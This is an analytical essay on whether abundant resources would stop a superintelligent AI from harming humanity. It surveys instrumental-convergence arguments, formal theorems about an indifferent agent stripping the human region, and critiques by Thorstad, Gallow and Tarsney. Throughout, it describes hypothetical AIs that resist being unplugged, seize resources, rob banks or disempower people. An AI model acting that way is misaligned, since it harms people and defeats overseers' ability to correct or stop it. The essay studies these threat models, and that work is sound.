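# Does Abundance Remove a Powerful Agent's Incentive to Harm Weaker Ones?

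## What the abundance argument claims

The mathematical physicist Frank Tipler, in *AI's Will Save Us All* (2015), predicted that artificial intelligences will leave Earth for good. Humans can live only in a thin layer of oxygen around one small planet, while AIs can live in space and will have the entire universe to expand into. Tipler concluded that the two have no reason to fight. He compared Earth to the East African Rift Valley, where humans originated. Almost all of them left, and he asked whether anyone wants to go back.

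Others start from the same fact about where resources are. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber told a summit audience that AIs will notice how little of the available matter and energy is in Earth's biosphere, TelecomTV's *Moonshot* reports. According to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), "e/accs", or effective accelerationists, who want faster AI development, commonly conclude that Earth will therefore be safe. Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless somebody stops its development, wrote the piece to rebut them.

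The argument is about a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than the best humans at practically every task. But the reasoning applies to any powerful agent with weaker neighbours, which is part of its appeal. It seems to require no knowledge of how AIs work, only the assumption that someone who already has plenty won't bother to rob the poor.

The Rift Valley comparison is weaker than it looks, because humanity spread over the globe without leaving the place it started from. Millions of people live in the Rift Valley today.

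### Goals and the means to them

Whether abundant resources elsewhere would make an AI harmless depends on what the AI wants resources for. A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake. An *instrumental incentive* is a reason to do something because it helps achieve a final goal, whatever that goal is. For example, one person may save money to buy a house while a neighbour saves to sail round the world. Their final goals differ, but both have an instrumental incentive to save.

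Steve Omohundro applied this to machines in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), arguing that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources "unless explicitly counteracted". In *AGI-08 Talk*, a conference transcript, Omohundro (2009) gives the example of a robot whose only aim is to play chess. The robot can't play once unplugged, so it has a reason to prevent the unplugging. It would play better with more computing power, and with money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. Nobody gave it a wish to hurt people, but nothing in a goal about chess counts against murder, as Omohundro (2013) observes in *Rational agents have universal drives*.

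The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) named this idea *instrumental convergence* in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis is that agents with very different final goals tend to want the same means. Bostrom lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology, and acquiring resources. Each would make success more likely for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue it. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" for this because it suggests an inner urge. Most people have good reason to file a tax return, for example, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

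Bostrom pairs this with a second thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If so, being superintelligent doesn't guarantee that an agent will be kind. The worry is then *indifference*, where the agent places no value, positive or negative, on what happens to the weaker party. The chess robot is indifferent to people in this sense.

Some philosophers think that writers on AI risk infer too much from instrumental convergence, because an agent can find something useful and still not pursue it. David Thorstad has many uses for money but would not rob a bank, even if certain to get away with it. Thorstad uses this example in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) to argue that anyone who claims AIs would disempower humanity must show that they would want power badly enough to accept that result. Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic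 in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). Tarsney sees some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal but thinks it may predict little, because one often cannot rank an agent's options by the power they bring without knowing its final goals. The prediction is firmer for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which are the agents the abundance argument is about.

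Thorstad's bank example also gives the abundance argument little support. Thorstad's reasons for not robbing the bank are concern for other people, for fairness and for the rule of law, and they don't include already having enough money.

### The four premises

Tipler's essay is very short and leaves most of the reasoning unstated. Written out so that each step can be checked, the argument needs something like this:

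1. The powerful harm the weak because they want what the weak hold.
2. The richer an agent is, the less it wants more.
3. At some level of wealth, taking is no longer worth its cost.
4. The agent has no other reason to harm the weak.

If all four premises hold, a rich enough agent leaves the weak alone even if it doesn't care about them at all. Yudkowsky points out that an AI that did care about people could keep them alive with very modest resources, so the size of the Solar System wouldn't matter. The abundance argument is therefore useful only if it holds for an indifferent agent.

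Both sides largely accept Premise 1. It is what one would expect from instrumental convergence, and the pessimists rely on it as heavily as Tipler does. Omohundro even agrees that most resources are in space and that AIs will go there to get them. But he thinks AIs will also have a reason to acquire resources that others hold, by trade, theft or worse.

Premise 2 borrows from economics. The *marginal value* of a resource is how much one more unit is worth to an agent that already holds a given amount, and for people it usually falls as the amount grows. A second coat is worth less than the first. In *My thoughts on AI safety* (2025), as extracted in Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* (2025), the economics blogger Noah Smith extends this idea by supposing that an AI could rewrite its own goals until it reached a "bliss point", a state in which nothing more would make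 it better off. Such an AI would have no use for infinite water, energy or land. Smith would even encourage this by giving fairly smart AIs the ability to turn themselves into harmless stoners. However, Omohundro and Bostrom both expect an agent, with some exceptions, to guard its final goals against change, because an agent with new goals will stop working for the old ones. For example, a robot that chooses whatever would produce the most chess has no reason to turn itself into a contented robot that plays none.

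Bostrom also addresses premise 2. He argues that a superintelligence with mature technology could use matter and energy for almost any goal. It could build faster computers, create new lives, or add backup systems or defences, and such projects could easily use up more than one planet. People gather wealth largely for status, mates and influence, but Bostrom calls it "entirely unwarranted" to suppose that a superintelligence without social rivals would settle for a modest amount, perhaps enough to run its own mind.

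Premise 3 is stronger than premise 2, though the two are easy to confuse. It concerns the *net gain*, which is the value of what an agent takes minus what it gives up to take it. The value of one more unit can keep falling forever and still exceed what the agent gives up to get it. The agent has reason to stop only when the value drops below that level, and the same technology that makes an agent rich tends to make taking easier. Bostrom gives the example of a self-reproducing space probe. After the initial effort of building and launching one successful probe, an AI could gradually colonise much of the observable universe, so even slightly useful resources would be worth acquiring. Bostrom allows that agents without such technology would hold back, as possibly would those that face rivals of similar strength. An AI far more powerful than everyone else fits neither description.

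Tipler defends premise 4 separately, citing the psychologist Steven Pinker for the finding that violence declines as technological civilisation advances. Tipler attributes the decline to science's dependence on the free and peaceful exchange of ideas, and expects AIs to be "born" with the same non-violent attitude. This is a claim about the character of AIs, and its truth doesn't depend on the size of the universe. If it were true, people would be safe from attack even in a small universe.

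### Three meanings of abundance

People who say an AI will have "more than enough" can mean quite different things, and the argument seems plausible partly because it shifts between these meanings.

People who make the abundance argument may mean, as Tipler and Schmidhuber do, that the AI holds or can reach a large stock of resources. But a farmer with a thousand hectares may still want the field next door, and the thousand hectares make it easier to buy. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, 2016) singles out Tipler and responds with theorems about when an agent strips a region it doesn't care about. It argues that more energy elsewhere is "not sufficient", because the agent can collect that energy and Earth's as well.

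Or they may mean that the AI's goal is fulfilled. Even a poor couple has no use for another stamp, however cheap, once they have posted the last of their wedding invitations. Smith's bliss point is abundance in this sense. It would remove the AI's incentive to acquire more, but because of the nature of its goal, not because of how much it has.

Or they may mean that the AI would lose almost nothing by leaving humanity alone. Walkers can step over a snail with almost no effort, but those who don't look or don't mind still tread on snails. Having little to lose removes an obstacle to sparing people, but it doesn't give the AI a reason to spare them. Even a faint reason may be enough, though. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues in a comment on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* that when an AI loses so little by sparing people, even tiny preferences about them will outweigh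 the gain from taking what they have. Soares's post is about an AI with no such preferences, and much of their dispute is over how likely such complete indifference is.

From here on, *abundance* means that an agent holds far more resources than the weaker party does, though the agent may still want more. A *satiable goal* is one that a finite amount of resources fulfils completely. The *cost of sparing* is what the powerful agent gives up by leaving the weaker party its resources.

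### Three kinds of harm

We also need to distinguish between kinds of harm. A beekeeper who harvests honey takes something the bees have. A builder who pours a foundation over an ants' nest wants nothing the ants have and may not know they are there, so the damage is a side effect. A householder who destroys a wasps' nest above the front door also wants nothing the wasps have, but does it to remove a threat.

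Wealth affects these cases differently. A beekeeper who becomes rich might leave the honey in the hive, but rich people build more than poor people do and are no more willing to tolerate wasps. Premises 2 and 3 cover only harm that comes from taking, so premise 4 has to rule out every other kind, including harm from accidents and carelessness, which is more than its wording suggests. If it rules out only motives for harm, the whole argument could hold and a builder with no reason to harm the ants could still pour concrete over their nest.

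All three kinds appear in the literature on AI. Bostrom remarks in a footnote that human beings "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources". Soares gives an example of a side effect, in which an AI encloses the Sun to collect its energy and freezes the Earth, though it wanted nothing there. Christiano thinks it more plausible that very fast industrial growth would accidentally wreck the climate that people need. Yudkowsky and Soares make a related point in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, from the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Even an AI that wants only a few solar systems would start on Earth, because the nearest materials are there. Humanity could also be a threat, since people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might compete with the first.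 Controlling a galaxy's resources would not remove that threat, and may give the AI more to protect.

### Why other species serve as evidence

Nobody has yet observed a superintelligence dealing with a weaker party, but human treatment of other animals is probably the best-documented comparable case. People have long been far more capable than other animals, and over the last few centuries they have also become enormously richer. They are close to indifferent to most creatures most of the time. Animals can't bargain, vote or mount much of a defence, so any restraint people have shown must come mainly from people themselves.

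Both camps appeal to humanity's record. Smith finds it encouraging and believes that as societies grow richer, their consumption shifts from goods towards services and they place less and less of a burden on natural resources. Economists study a related hypothesis, called the environmental Kuznets curve, that environmental harm first rises and then falls as income per person grows. Yudkowsky and Soares point to chimpanzees. Hardly anyone hates chimpanzees and many people work to protect them, yet they are endangered because people also want land and timber. Humans moved into the chimpanzees' forests even though they already had plenty of space.

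One anecdote on each side settles little. People who spare animals may do so because they are wealthy enough to forgo the gains from harming them or because they have come to care about them, and only restraint that comes from wealth alone would be much evidence about how an indifferent AI would act. We need to know what each premise predicts to know what to look for in the history. We therefore examine the premises first, starting with a model of when a powerful agent gains by taking from weaker ones, and then turn to the history of land, wild animals and farm animals.

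## When taking from the weak still pays: a formal model

Tipler's prediction appeared in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), a collection of short essays, and drew a mathematical reply, Benson-Tilsen and Soares's *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Soares ran at the time, announced the paper in November 2015 in a post titled *New paper* (2015). The paper came out in the proceedings of a 2016 workshop.

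Omohundro and Bostrom had argued informally that almost any agent would want more resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares wanted to know exactly which assumptions lead an agent to leave part of the universe alone. They warn that their proofs are easy and will seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's claim obvious. But with the argument in mathematical form, we can look for where abundance is supposed to make a difference.

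### Regions, resources and lunches

In the model, the universe consists of *n* separate regions, each in some state. At each time step, the agent chooses an action for each region, and that action and the region's current state determine its next state. Humans live in one of the regions, *h*.

The agent also has a pool of resources, which can include energy, matter, machines and techniques. At each step it assigns some of them to regions, and what it can do in a region depends on what it has assigned there. The model can represent space travel by preventing the agent from affecting a distant region until it has used the resources needed to get there. Actions may use resources up, return them or produce new ones, and unassigned resources stay in the pool.

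A *utility function* represents what the agent wants by giving each outcome a number, which is higher the more the agent values that outcome. Here the number is a sum over regions:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

In this formula, sᵢ is the final state of region *i*, and Uᵢ(sᵢ) is the value the agent places on it. A *strategy* is a complete list of actions and assignments, and the agent picks one with the highest total. Only the final state counts, so delay does not in itself lower the total. The agent can also work in every region at once, so it never has to neglect one region to attend to another.

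The agent is indifferent to *h* if Uₕ is constant, so that Uₕ(s) = Uₕ(s′) for any two states s and s′. A crowded city in *h* then adds the same amount to the total as a bare rock. Such an agent acts in *h* only for the sake of the effects on other regions.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call an action *null* if it produces no new resources. A plan for one region is a *cheap lunch* if every action returns all the resources it uses and at least one action produces something extra. Picking apples with a ladder is a cheap lunch, because the ladder is still there afterwards. Picking apples that hang within reach is a *free lunch*, because it requires no resources. Their own example of a cheap lunch is solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it, although their formal definition doesn't allow even a temporary loss. A cheap lunch is *compatible* with the agent's plans for other regions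 if it needs only resources that those plans leave free. Picking apples with the ladder is not compatible with a plan that uses the ladder to mend the roof at the same time.

### The three theorems

Let u be the highest total the agent can reach outside *h* without any new resources from *h*. Let b be a plan for the other regions that the agent could carry out with the proceeds of a compatible cheap lunch in *h*, and let U(b) be the total it would reach there. The theorems are as follows.

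- Theorem 1: If Uₕ is constant, and *h* contains a cheap lunch compatible with some optimal strategy, then at least one optimal strategy includes a non-null action in *h*.
- Theorem 2: If Uₕ is constant and U(b) > u, then every optimal strategy includes a non-null action in *h*.
- Theorem 3: Let Δₕ be the largest difference that the state of *h* can make to the agent, max |Uₕ(s) − Uₕ(s′)|. If U(b) > u + Δₕ, then every optimal strategy includes a non-null action in *h*.

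The proof of Theorem 1 adds the cheap lunch to an optimal strategy. The cheap lunch uses only free resources and returns them all, so nothing changes in the other regions, and the agent is indifferent to changes in *h*. Total utility therefore stays the same, so the new strategy is also optimal.

Theorem 2 holds because a strategy with only null actions in *h* scores at most u in the other regions plus a constant k for *h*, while taking the lunch and carrying out plan b scores U(b) + k, which is more. Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that cares about *h*, provided it can gain more in the other regions than it could lose in *h*.

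The conditions do not include the agent's wealth. A richer agent can reach a higher u, but it can usually reach a higher U(b) too, and the result depends only on how the two compare. As long as extra resources still help the agent, every optimal plan takes resources from the region where the weaker party lives.

Suppose instead that extra resources no longer help, perhaps because the agent has already fulfilled a satiable goal. Then U(b) is no greater than u, and Theorem 2 doesn't apply. But Theorem 1 still does, so if there is a compatible cheap lunch in *h*, one of the agent's best plans includes taking something from there. Plans that leave *h* alone may be equally good, and the model doesn't determine which the agent will choose. An agent that gains nothing from extra resources may therefore still take them.

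Wealth may make the theorems easier to apply. If an agent needs every machine it owns for more important work, a cheap lunch in *h* may not be compatible with its plans, whereas an agent with many idle machines can spare some for *h*.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that an indifferent AI would leave humanity alone, as Tipler expects, only if stripping Earth used more resources than it yielded. They find this implausible because each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds, on average, about another 100 million joules in living matter. Those figures measure what an AI could collect, and they give no matching estimate of the energy needed to collect it. Instead, Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that humans have readily drawn a surplus from the same biosphere. That seems to be good evidence about an AI that starts out on Earth, as the first one presumably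 would, but weaker evidence about one that has already left and would have to come back.

### Taking and harming

The theorems are about resources, and a non-null action in *h* need not hurt the people there. An AI that copied every book in a library would gain something new, and the readers would lose nothing. Buying copper at the market price is also non-null, and strictly speaking, one such purchase could satisfy the conclusion of Theorem 2. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that their agent would trade with people if trade brought in more than force.

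The reverse also holds, since an agent that flattens a city and collects nothing from the rubble has taken only null actions.

The theorems imply disaster only if we also assume that the agent keeps taking as long as anything useful is left. This assumption is plausible for an agent that maximises a total, but whether it holds depends on what *h* contains and on how much each further unit is worth elsewhere.

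In one respect the model probably understates the danger. A region's next state depends only on its present state and on what the agent does there, so nothing the agent builds in one region can affect another. The model therefore can't represent Soares's example of an AI that freezes the Earth by enclosing the Sun, and it can represent people who threaten the agent's projects elsewhere only crudely. The paper acknowledges that wholly independent regions are unrealistic, but uses them to describe an agent whose only interest in a region is as a source of supplies.

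### The Bit Universe

The paper also gives a toy example, the Bit Universe, in which the agent keeps taking resources. Every region contains the same number of bits, *m*, and each bit is 0, 1 or X. The agent can *burn* a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also spend one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. It aims to end up with as many ones as possible, and it may give more weight to some regions than to others.

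Suppose each region has four bits. There are 25 regions besides *h*, with 100 bits between them, all zeros. The agent values a one in any of these regions equally and is indifferent to *h*. If it leaves *h* alone, the best it can do is burn 50 of the outside bits and use the energy to turn the other 50 into ones, which gives a score of 50. If it burns the four human bits first, it needs to burn only 48 outside bits. It then has 52 units of energy, enough to turn the remaining 52 zeros into ones, so it scores 52.

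Now make the agent richer by adding regions:

| Zeros outside *h* | Best score if it spares *h* | Best score if it burns *h* | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 52 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,002 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 500,002 | 2 |

The gain falls from 4% of the total to 0.0004%. A person might see 500,000 and 500,002 as practically equal, but an agent that picks the highest score has just as much reason to burn *h* in the last row as in the first. In general, Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if there are at least *m* zeros outside *h*, every optimal strategy burns all the bits in *h* or all but one. One bit may be left when the numbers are odd, because the last unit of energy may have no use.

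Extra resources can also be worthless in this universe. If the 100 outside bits are all ones from the start, the score is already at its maximum of 100. Burning the human bits would give the agent four units of energy, but it would score 100 either way, so *h* survives only if the agent happens to choose a plan that spares it.

Suppose next that the agent isn't quite indifferent. It values each one in *h* at w, compared with 1 elsewhere, and all four human bits are ones. With 100 zeros outside, sparing *h* is worth 50 + 4w and burning it is worth 52, so the agent burns *h* if w is less than 0.5. With a million zeros outside, the threshold is still 0.5. (A small concern for the weak can do better when the value of extra resources elsewhere falls with wealth.)

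A larger w would not give the people in *h* what they want either. If they liked their bits in the pattern 0101, an agent with w above 1 would turn the bits into 1111, and an agent with w between 0.5 and 1 would keep the two ones and burn the two zeros. According to the paper, a powerful agent that cares about a region in its own way usually either uses the region up or remakes it.

### When wealth drops out of the decision

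A falling marginal value is not enough to change the result in the Bit Universe. The model may look rigged because each additional 1 is worth as much to the agent as the last, whereas Premise 2 of the abundance argument was that the richer an agent is, the less it values further gains.

Suppose an agent holds W units of energy, and that stripping *h* would cost it c units and yield g. If it spares *h* it ends up with W, and otherwise with W + g − c. Let v(x) be the value to the agent of having x units, and assume only that more is always better. Then

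v(W + g − c) > v(W) exactly when g > c.

The agent takes whenever the net gain is positive, however large W is, even if v rises more and more slowly. For example, if v is the natural logarithm, two extra units are worth about 0.02 to an agent that holds 100 and about 0.000002 to an agent that holds a million. The gain matters ten thousand times less to the richer agent, but so does the energy it would spend. So premise 2 is true of this agent, but premise 3 is false.

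It seems obvious that a billionaire won't stoop to pick up a penny. Stooping takes the same effort however rich he is, but the penny is worth less to him as his wealth grows. Suppose that taking likewise has a fixed disutility k, separate from any energy it uses. The agent now takes only if v(W + g) − v(W) > k. If v is again logarithmic, g is 5 units and k is 0.001, the agent stops taking once it has about 5,000 units. The abundance argument therefore needs a disutility that doesn't shrink along with the value of the spoils.

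People face many such costs, including tiredness, boredom and a short life, but it is less clear that an AI would. An AI short of time or attention could build another machine to do the job, which would take only energy and materials. Still, Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, warns against assuming that costs fall as intelligence rises. A cost is something an agent doesn't want, so calling an AI's costs low already assumes something about its desires.

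The net-gain rule also assumes that the agent knows what it will get. When the outcome is uncertain, wealth can matter again, though not always in Tipler's favour. If the logarithmic agent is offered an even chance of winning three units or losing two, it should refuse if it has four units but accept if it has a hundred. So a raid that is too risky for a poor agent may be worthwhile for a rich one. But a rich agent has more to lose from a war that could destroy a fixed share of everything it owns.

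### Would an AI be indifferent?

Several philosophers doubt that results like these tell us much about real AIs. Thorstad's 2026 paper separates three claims that people often conflate as "instrumental convergence". *Goal Realization* is the claim that certain things, such as resources, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* is the claim that they would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its power. Only the last would justify fears of a catastrophe, and Thorstad thinks nobody has established it.

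Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that agents will pursue resources because resources are useful, but only for agents that choose the option with the highest total utility. Their theorems don't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because a non-null action may be trivial and the theorems don't show that many AIs would be indifferent to people.

The 2026 paper does not discuss this model, but Thorstad (2024) examines it at length in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. Thorstad's summary differs slightly from the original. For example, its agent adds up utility over time, while the original scores only the final state. Thorstad accepts that an agent with no concern for a region will strip it when that is easy, and finds this no more surprising than a person who cares little for the welfare of coffee beans grinding them every morning. But the argument from power-seeking is supposed to cover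 a wide variety of agents, including some that care about humanity, and Theorems 1 and 2 establish nothing about those.

This is a fair complaint against anyone who uses the theorems to predict catastrophe. But it doesn't help the abundance argument, which is meant to show that even an indifferent agent would be safe. Thorstad's view of indifferent agents is consistent with the theorems, and becoming rich doesn't give such an agent a reason to spare what it uses.

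The disagreement over Theorem 3 is more serious, because Theorem 3 covers agents that care somewhat about the human region. Thorstad points out that somebody has to choose the weight w. Human designers would presumably make it large, and then the agent would move resources into the human region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares would answer that the agent would still remake the region to suit itself, because human preferences are complicated and the agent's own are independent of them. Thorstad correctly replies that their theorems don't support this claim. Theorems of this kind can't settle it, because it depends on how hard it is to give an AI the right goals.

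Thorstad describes two ways the designers could fail. An AI might put far too little value on avoiding human disempowerment, which Thorstad calls *catastrophic underweighting*. Or it might value something else so highly that this outweighs even a proper concern for humanity, which he calls *rapid swamping*. Underweighting makes Δₕ small on one side of the inequality in Theorem 3, and swamping makes U(b) − u large on the other.

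Thorstad doubts that either is likely, partly because language models already understand moral reasons. When asked to imagine itself as a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, GPT-4o wrote that it would not give everybody tumours to speed up the research. One chat answer is weak evidence about what a far more powerful system would do, but it is evidence against the old picture of a machine that takes every instruction literally.

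Thorstad's 2024 paper also suggests some repairs, such as a ceiling on utility, risk aversion, or moral rules the agent may not break. Under the net-gain rule, a ceiling won't restrain an indifferent agent that can still get a little closer to it. It could restrain an agent with some concern for *h*, because the gains available elsewhere might shrink below Δₕ. A rule against robbing people would work at any level of wealth, if the designers could make the agent keep it.

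### What the model leaves out of the agent's choice

Gallow criticizes the structure of the model. Being a billionaire might help Gallow in many ways, but Gallow isn't likely to try to become one, because the money isn't worth the time it would take. Benson-Tilsen and Soares subtract the resources an action uses, but no other drawbacks, so their utility function can't represent an agent that dislikes the act of taking or resents the interruption.

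Gallow calls this a "small world" assumption, meaning that the outcomes the agent cares about don't include which choice it made. An AI that most wants to calculate the digits of π, for instance, might prefer not to interrupt its work to dismantle humanity. Gathering resources would also delay an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Neither AI would have this reason to hold back in the model, where delay doesn't matter and the agent can work everywhere at once. Such delays are the kind of fixed cost that the abundance argument needs. But they would protect people from a poor AI as well as a rich one, and an AI with a longer project than fetching milk might well find the delay worthwhile.

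Gallow also imagines a superintelligence with randomly chosen desires and asks what it would probably do. Given any two options, it is as likely to prefer one as the other. When it has more than two options, or a series of decisions to make, it leans towards choices that leave less to chance and those that leave it more options later, and in many cases towards keeping its present desires. Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources.

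Even the biases that exist may be slight. A person who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but isn't likely to say either.

Gallow's results don't contradict Theorem 2, because Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume an agent that is indifferent to *h*, while Gallow asks what agents with random desires would tend to do. Such agents would almost never be exactly indifferent to anything, so Gallow's results count against using the theorem as evidence that most possible AIs would strip the Earth.

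Alexander Turner, who proved some later and better-known theorems about power, makes a related point in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*. The world determines how much success an AI must give up to act safely, but whether the AI will accept that loss depends on how it chooses its plans. Turner argues that any prediction of dangerous behaviour must make assumptions about how the AI chooses. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model assumes that the agent always picks the highest total, so it never gives up even two points out of half a million.

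Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem doesn't rely on counting goals, so some of the criticisms in this literature don't apply to it. Turner and colleagues did count goals when they showed in 2021 that, in a certain sense, most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes favour keeping options open, and hence avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replies with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an AI can enter but never leave. Since Dreamland contains so many options, the same reasoning implies that most AIs would go in. Thorstad also objects that the number of goals that would favour a bad action is little evidence of what a particular agent will do.

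### When seeking power takes it from others

Tarsney says that the older theorems depend on quite special assumptions. One is that the agent adds up rewards over time and discounts later ones. That assumption doesn't apply to Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, in which only the final state counts, but their division of the world into regions, with particular rules for how resources grow, is certainly special. Tarsney therefore does without regions and defines power as the range of results an agent can bring about, or more exactly, the set of probability distributions over outcomes from which it can choose.

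Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose one situation over another if the first offers everything the second does and more. If the first situation extends the agent's options in every direction, practically any such agent will choose it, and will accept at least a small risk to get it. Money, energy and computing power might extend an agent's options this way, though Tarsney admits that this involves a good deal of idealisation. So something like Theorem 2 still holds without the regions.

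But suppose there are three possible outcomes. An agent can rule out one of them, leaving an even chance of the other two, or it can raise the chance of one to 60% and leave the others at 20% each. An agent that would be happy with anything except one awful outcome should take the first option and rule that outcome out. An agent that wants only one of the three should take the second, for a 60% chance instead of 50%. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents will choose if we know nothing about their goals.

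Tarsney also leaves open when seeking power means taking it from somebody else. If friends ordering a pizza would all accept any topping that one of them suggested, each has absolute power over the pizza and nobody has lost any. Power becomes a contest when people want different things and won't give way. In the Bit Universe it is a contest from the start, because a bit that the agent has burned is gone for good. Using sunlight or land also mostly leaves less for others, while using knowledge mostly doesn't.

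Tarsney allows that even near-absolute power may not tempt an agent that would have to sacrifice a great deal to seek it, or whose prospects are already very good without it. An easy-to-please agent that has most of what it wants would gain little by taking over, while a hard-to-please agent with the same resources might gain a great deal.

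## Whether a goal can ever be fully satisfied

Whether a richer agent wants less, as premise 2 of the abundance argument has it, depends on the shape of the agent's values.

### Four shapes of value

As before, let v(x) be the value to an agent of having x units of resources. Four simple shapes cover most of the possibilities:

- *Linear*: v(x) = x. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, and can make one from each unit, has values of this shape.
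- *Logarithmic*: v(x) = ln x. Each doubling of wealth adds the same amount, and the total has no ceiling.
- *Bounded but always rising*: v(x) = 1 − e^(−0.01x). The total creeps towards 1 and never gets there.
- *Capped*: v(x) = x up to 500 units, and 500 from then on. This agent has a satiable goal.

The table shows what one more unit is worth to each agent. Each agent has its own scale, so values can be compared only within a row.

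| Shape | At wealth 10 | At wealth 1,000 | At wealth 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Logarithmic | 0.095 | 0.0010 | 0.0000010 |
| Bounded | 0.0090 | 0.00000045 | about 10⁻⁴³⁴⁵ |
| Capped at 500 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Premise 2 is false for the linear agent. It is true for the logarithmic and bounded agents, but neither ever stops wanting more. At a million units, the bounded agent's figure is a decimal point followed by 4,344 zeros and a 1, which under the net-gain rule is still enough for it to want more. Only the capped agent stops, and until it reaches its cap it behaves like the linear one. The cap may be very high. An AI that would be content with a galaxy has a satiable goal, but as Yudkowsky and Soares observe, that doesn't mean it would leave everything else to humans.

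The bounded agent is at least easy to deter. In the earlier example, a fixed disutility stopped the logarithmic agent at about 5,000 units. The same disutility would stop the bounded agent at about 390.

"Wants less" is also ambiguous. The philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill point out in *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) that numbers like those in the table describe which gambles an agent prefers, not how hard it will work. If an agent's eleventh dollar is worth more to it than its 1,001st, then it would rather have an even chance of $11 or $1,000 than an even chance of $10 or $1,001, but it might work equally hard for either dollar. Rich people tend to work less for an extra dollar because they dislike the effort, and Thornley and MacAskill think developers could probably train AIs not to mind it. Such an AI could satisfy premise 2 and still work as hard for its millionth unit as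 for its tenth.

### One unfilled want

In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a real AI would ever be fully satisfied, though they accept that some wants have a limit. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but people with enough air don't stockpile oxygen canisters. The same people would probably take an easy chance to make the world much better, and then the next one. If even one of an agent's wants has no limit, its wants as a whole have no limit. They expect an AI's wants to be numerous and messy, so at least one will probably be hard to satisfy.

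A single uncapped want can keep an agent from ever being fully satisfied. Suppose an agent has 99 capped wants, which 500 units of resources fully satisfy, and one logarithmic want with a millionth of the weight. After the first 500 units, every further unit goes to the logarithmic want and still adds some value.

Whether so small a want would justify action depends on what the action would use up or put at risk. If taking from others uses only spare resources, the want's small weight makes no difference, because those resources have no other use. The weight matters a great deal if taking puts the agent's satisfied wants at risk. Say those wants make up 99% of all the value the agent could have, and a failed attempt to seize the rest would lose everything. Then the agent should try only if its chance of success is above 99%. So a mostly satisfied agent has good reason to keep the peace with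 anyone who can hurt it. But this reason doesn't protect people who can't hurt it, and they are the people the abundance argument is supposed to reassure.

But Yudkowsky and Soares go too far when they infer that an AI with one unfilled want will prefer to spend all the universe's remaining resources on it. Its other wants may count against doing so, as Thorstad's concern for other people counts against his robbing a bank.

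They also describe two reasons an AI that already has everything it wants could keep taking resources. It might never be certain it had achieved its goal, or it might want to defend what it had achieved forever. Their example is an AI that wants only to paint one car red. It could use extra energy to make sure the car is red, then build defences so nobody could ever paint it blue. If it cared about the very distant future, it could also prepare for aliens who might arrive in millions of years.

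Uncertainty in effect turns the capped shape into the bounded one. If a red car is worth 1 and any other car 0, the expected value of a plan is the probability that the car ends up red. Suppose the remaining chance of failure halves with roughly every 70 units spent on checks and defences. The expected value of spending x units is then 1 − e^(−0.01x), which is the bounded agent's formula. This argument is probably better than the one about leftover wants, since it works even for an AI with a single, very modest goal.

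After 1,000 units, however, the chance of failure is down to about 1 in 22,000, so a fight over more resources could easily endanger the car more than it protected it. The AI would continue only if taking more was almost perfectly safe. Endless defence also requires a goal with no end date. An AI that wants the car to be red at noon on Tuesday has no reason to protect it afterwards.

### Whether trained systems maximise

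All of this assumes an agent that picks whichever option has the highest expected value. Tarsney also assumes this and calls it the standard account of how to pursue goals rationally. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) rejects it, arguing that neither rationality nor practical pressure requires advanced AIs to behave this way. In a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Joe Carlsmith accepts that an AI with quite alien drives might still reject seizing power, but he thinks relying on that would be dangerous.

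Current models give some evidence about the shape of an AI's values, though not about whether it maximises. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports the "risk premium" of several language models, the share of a gamble's average payoff that a model would give up to avoid the risk. As stakes increased from the lowest level to $10 million, the premium rose from about 5% to roughly 15% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5, and from zero to about 8% for GPT 5.6 Sol. For two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, it stayed within 4 percentage points of zero at all stakes.

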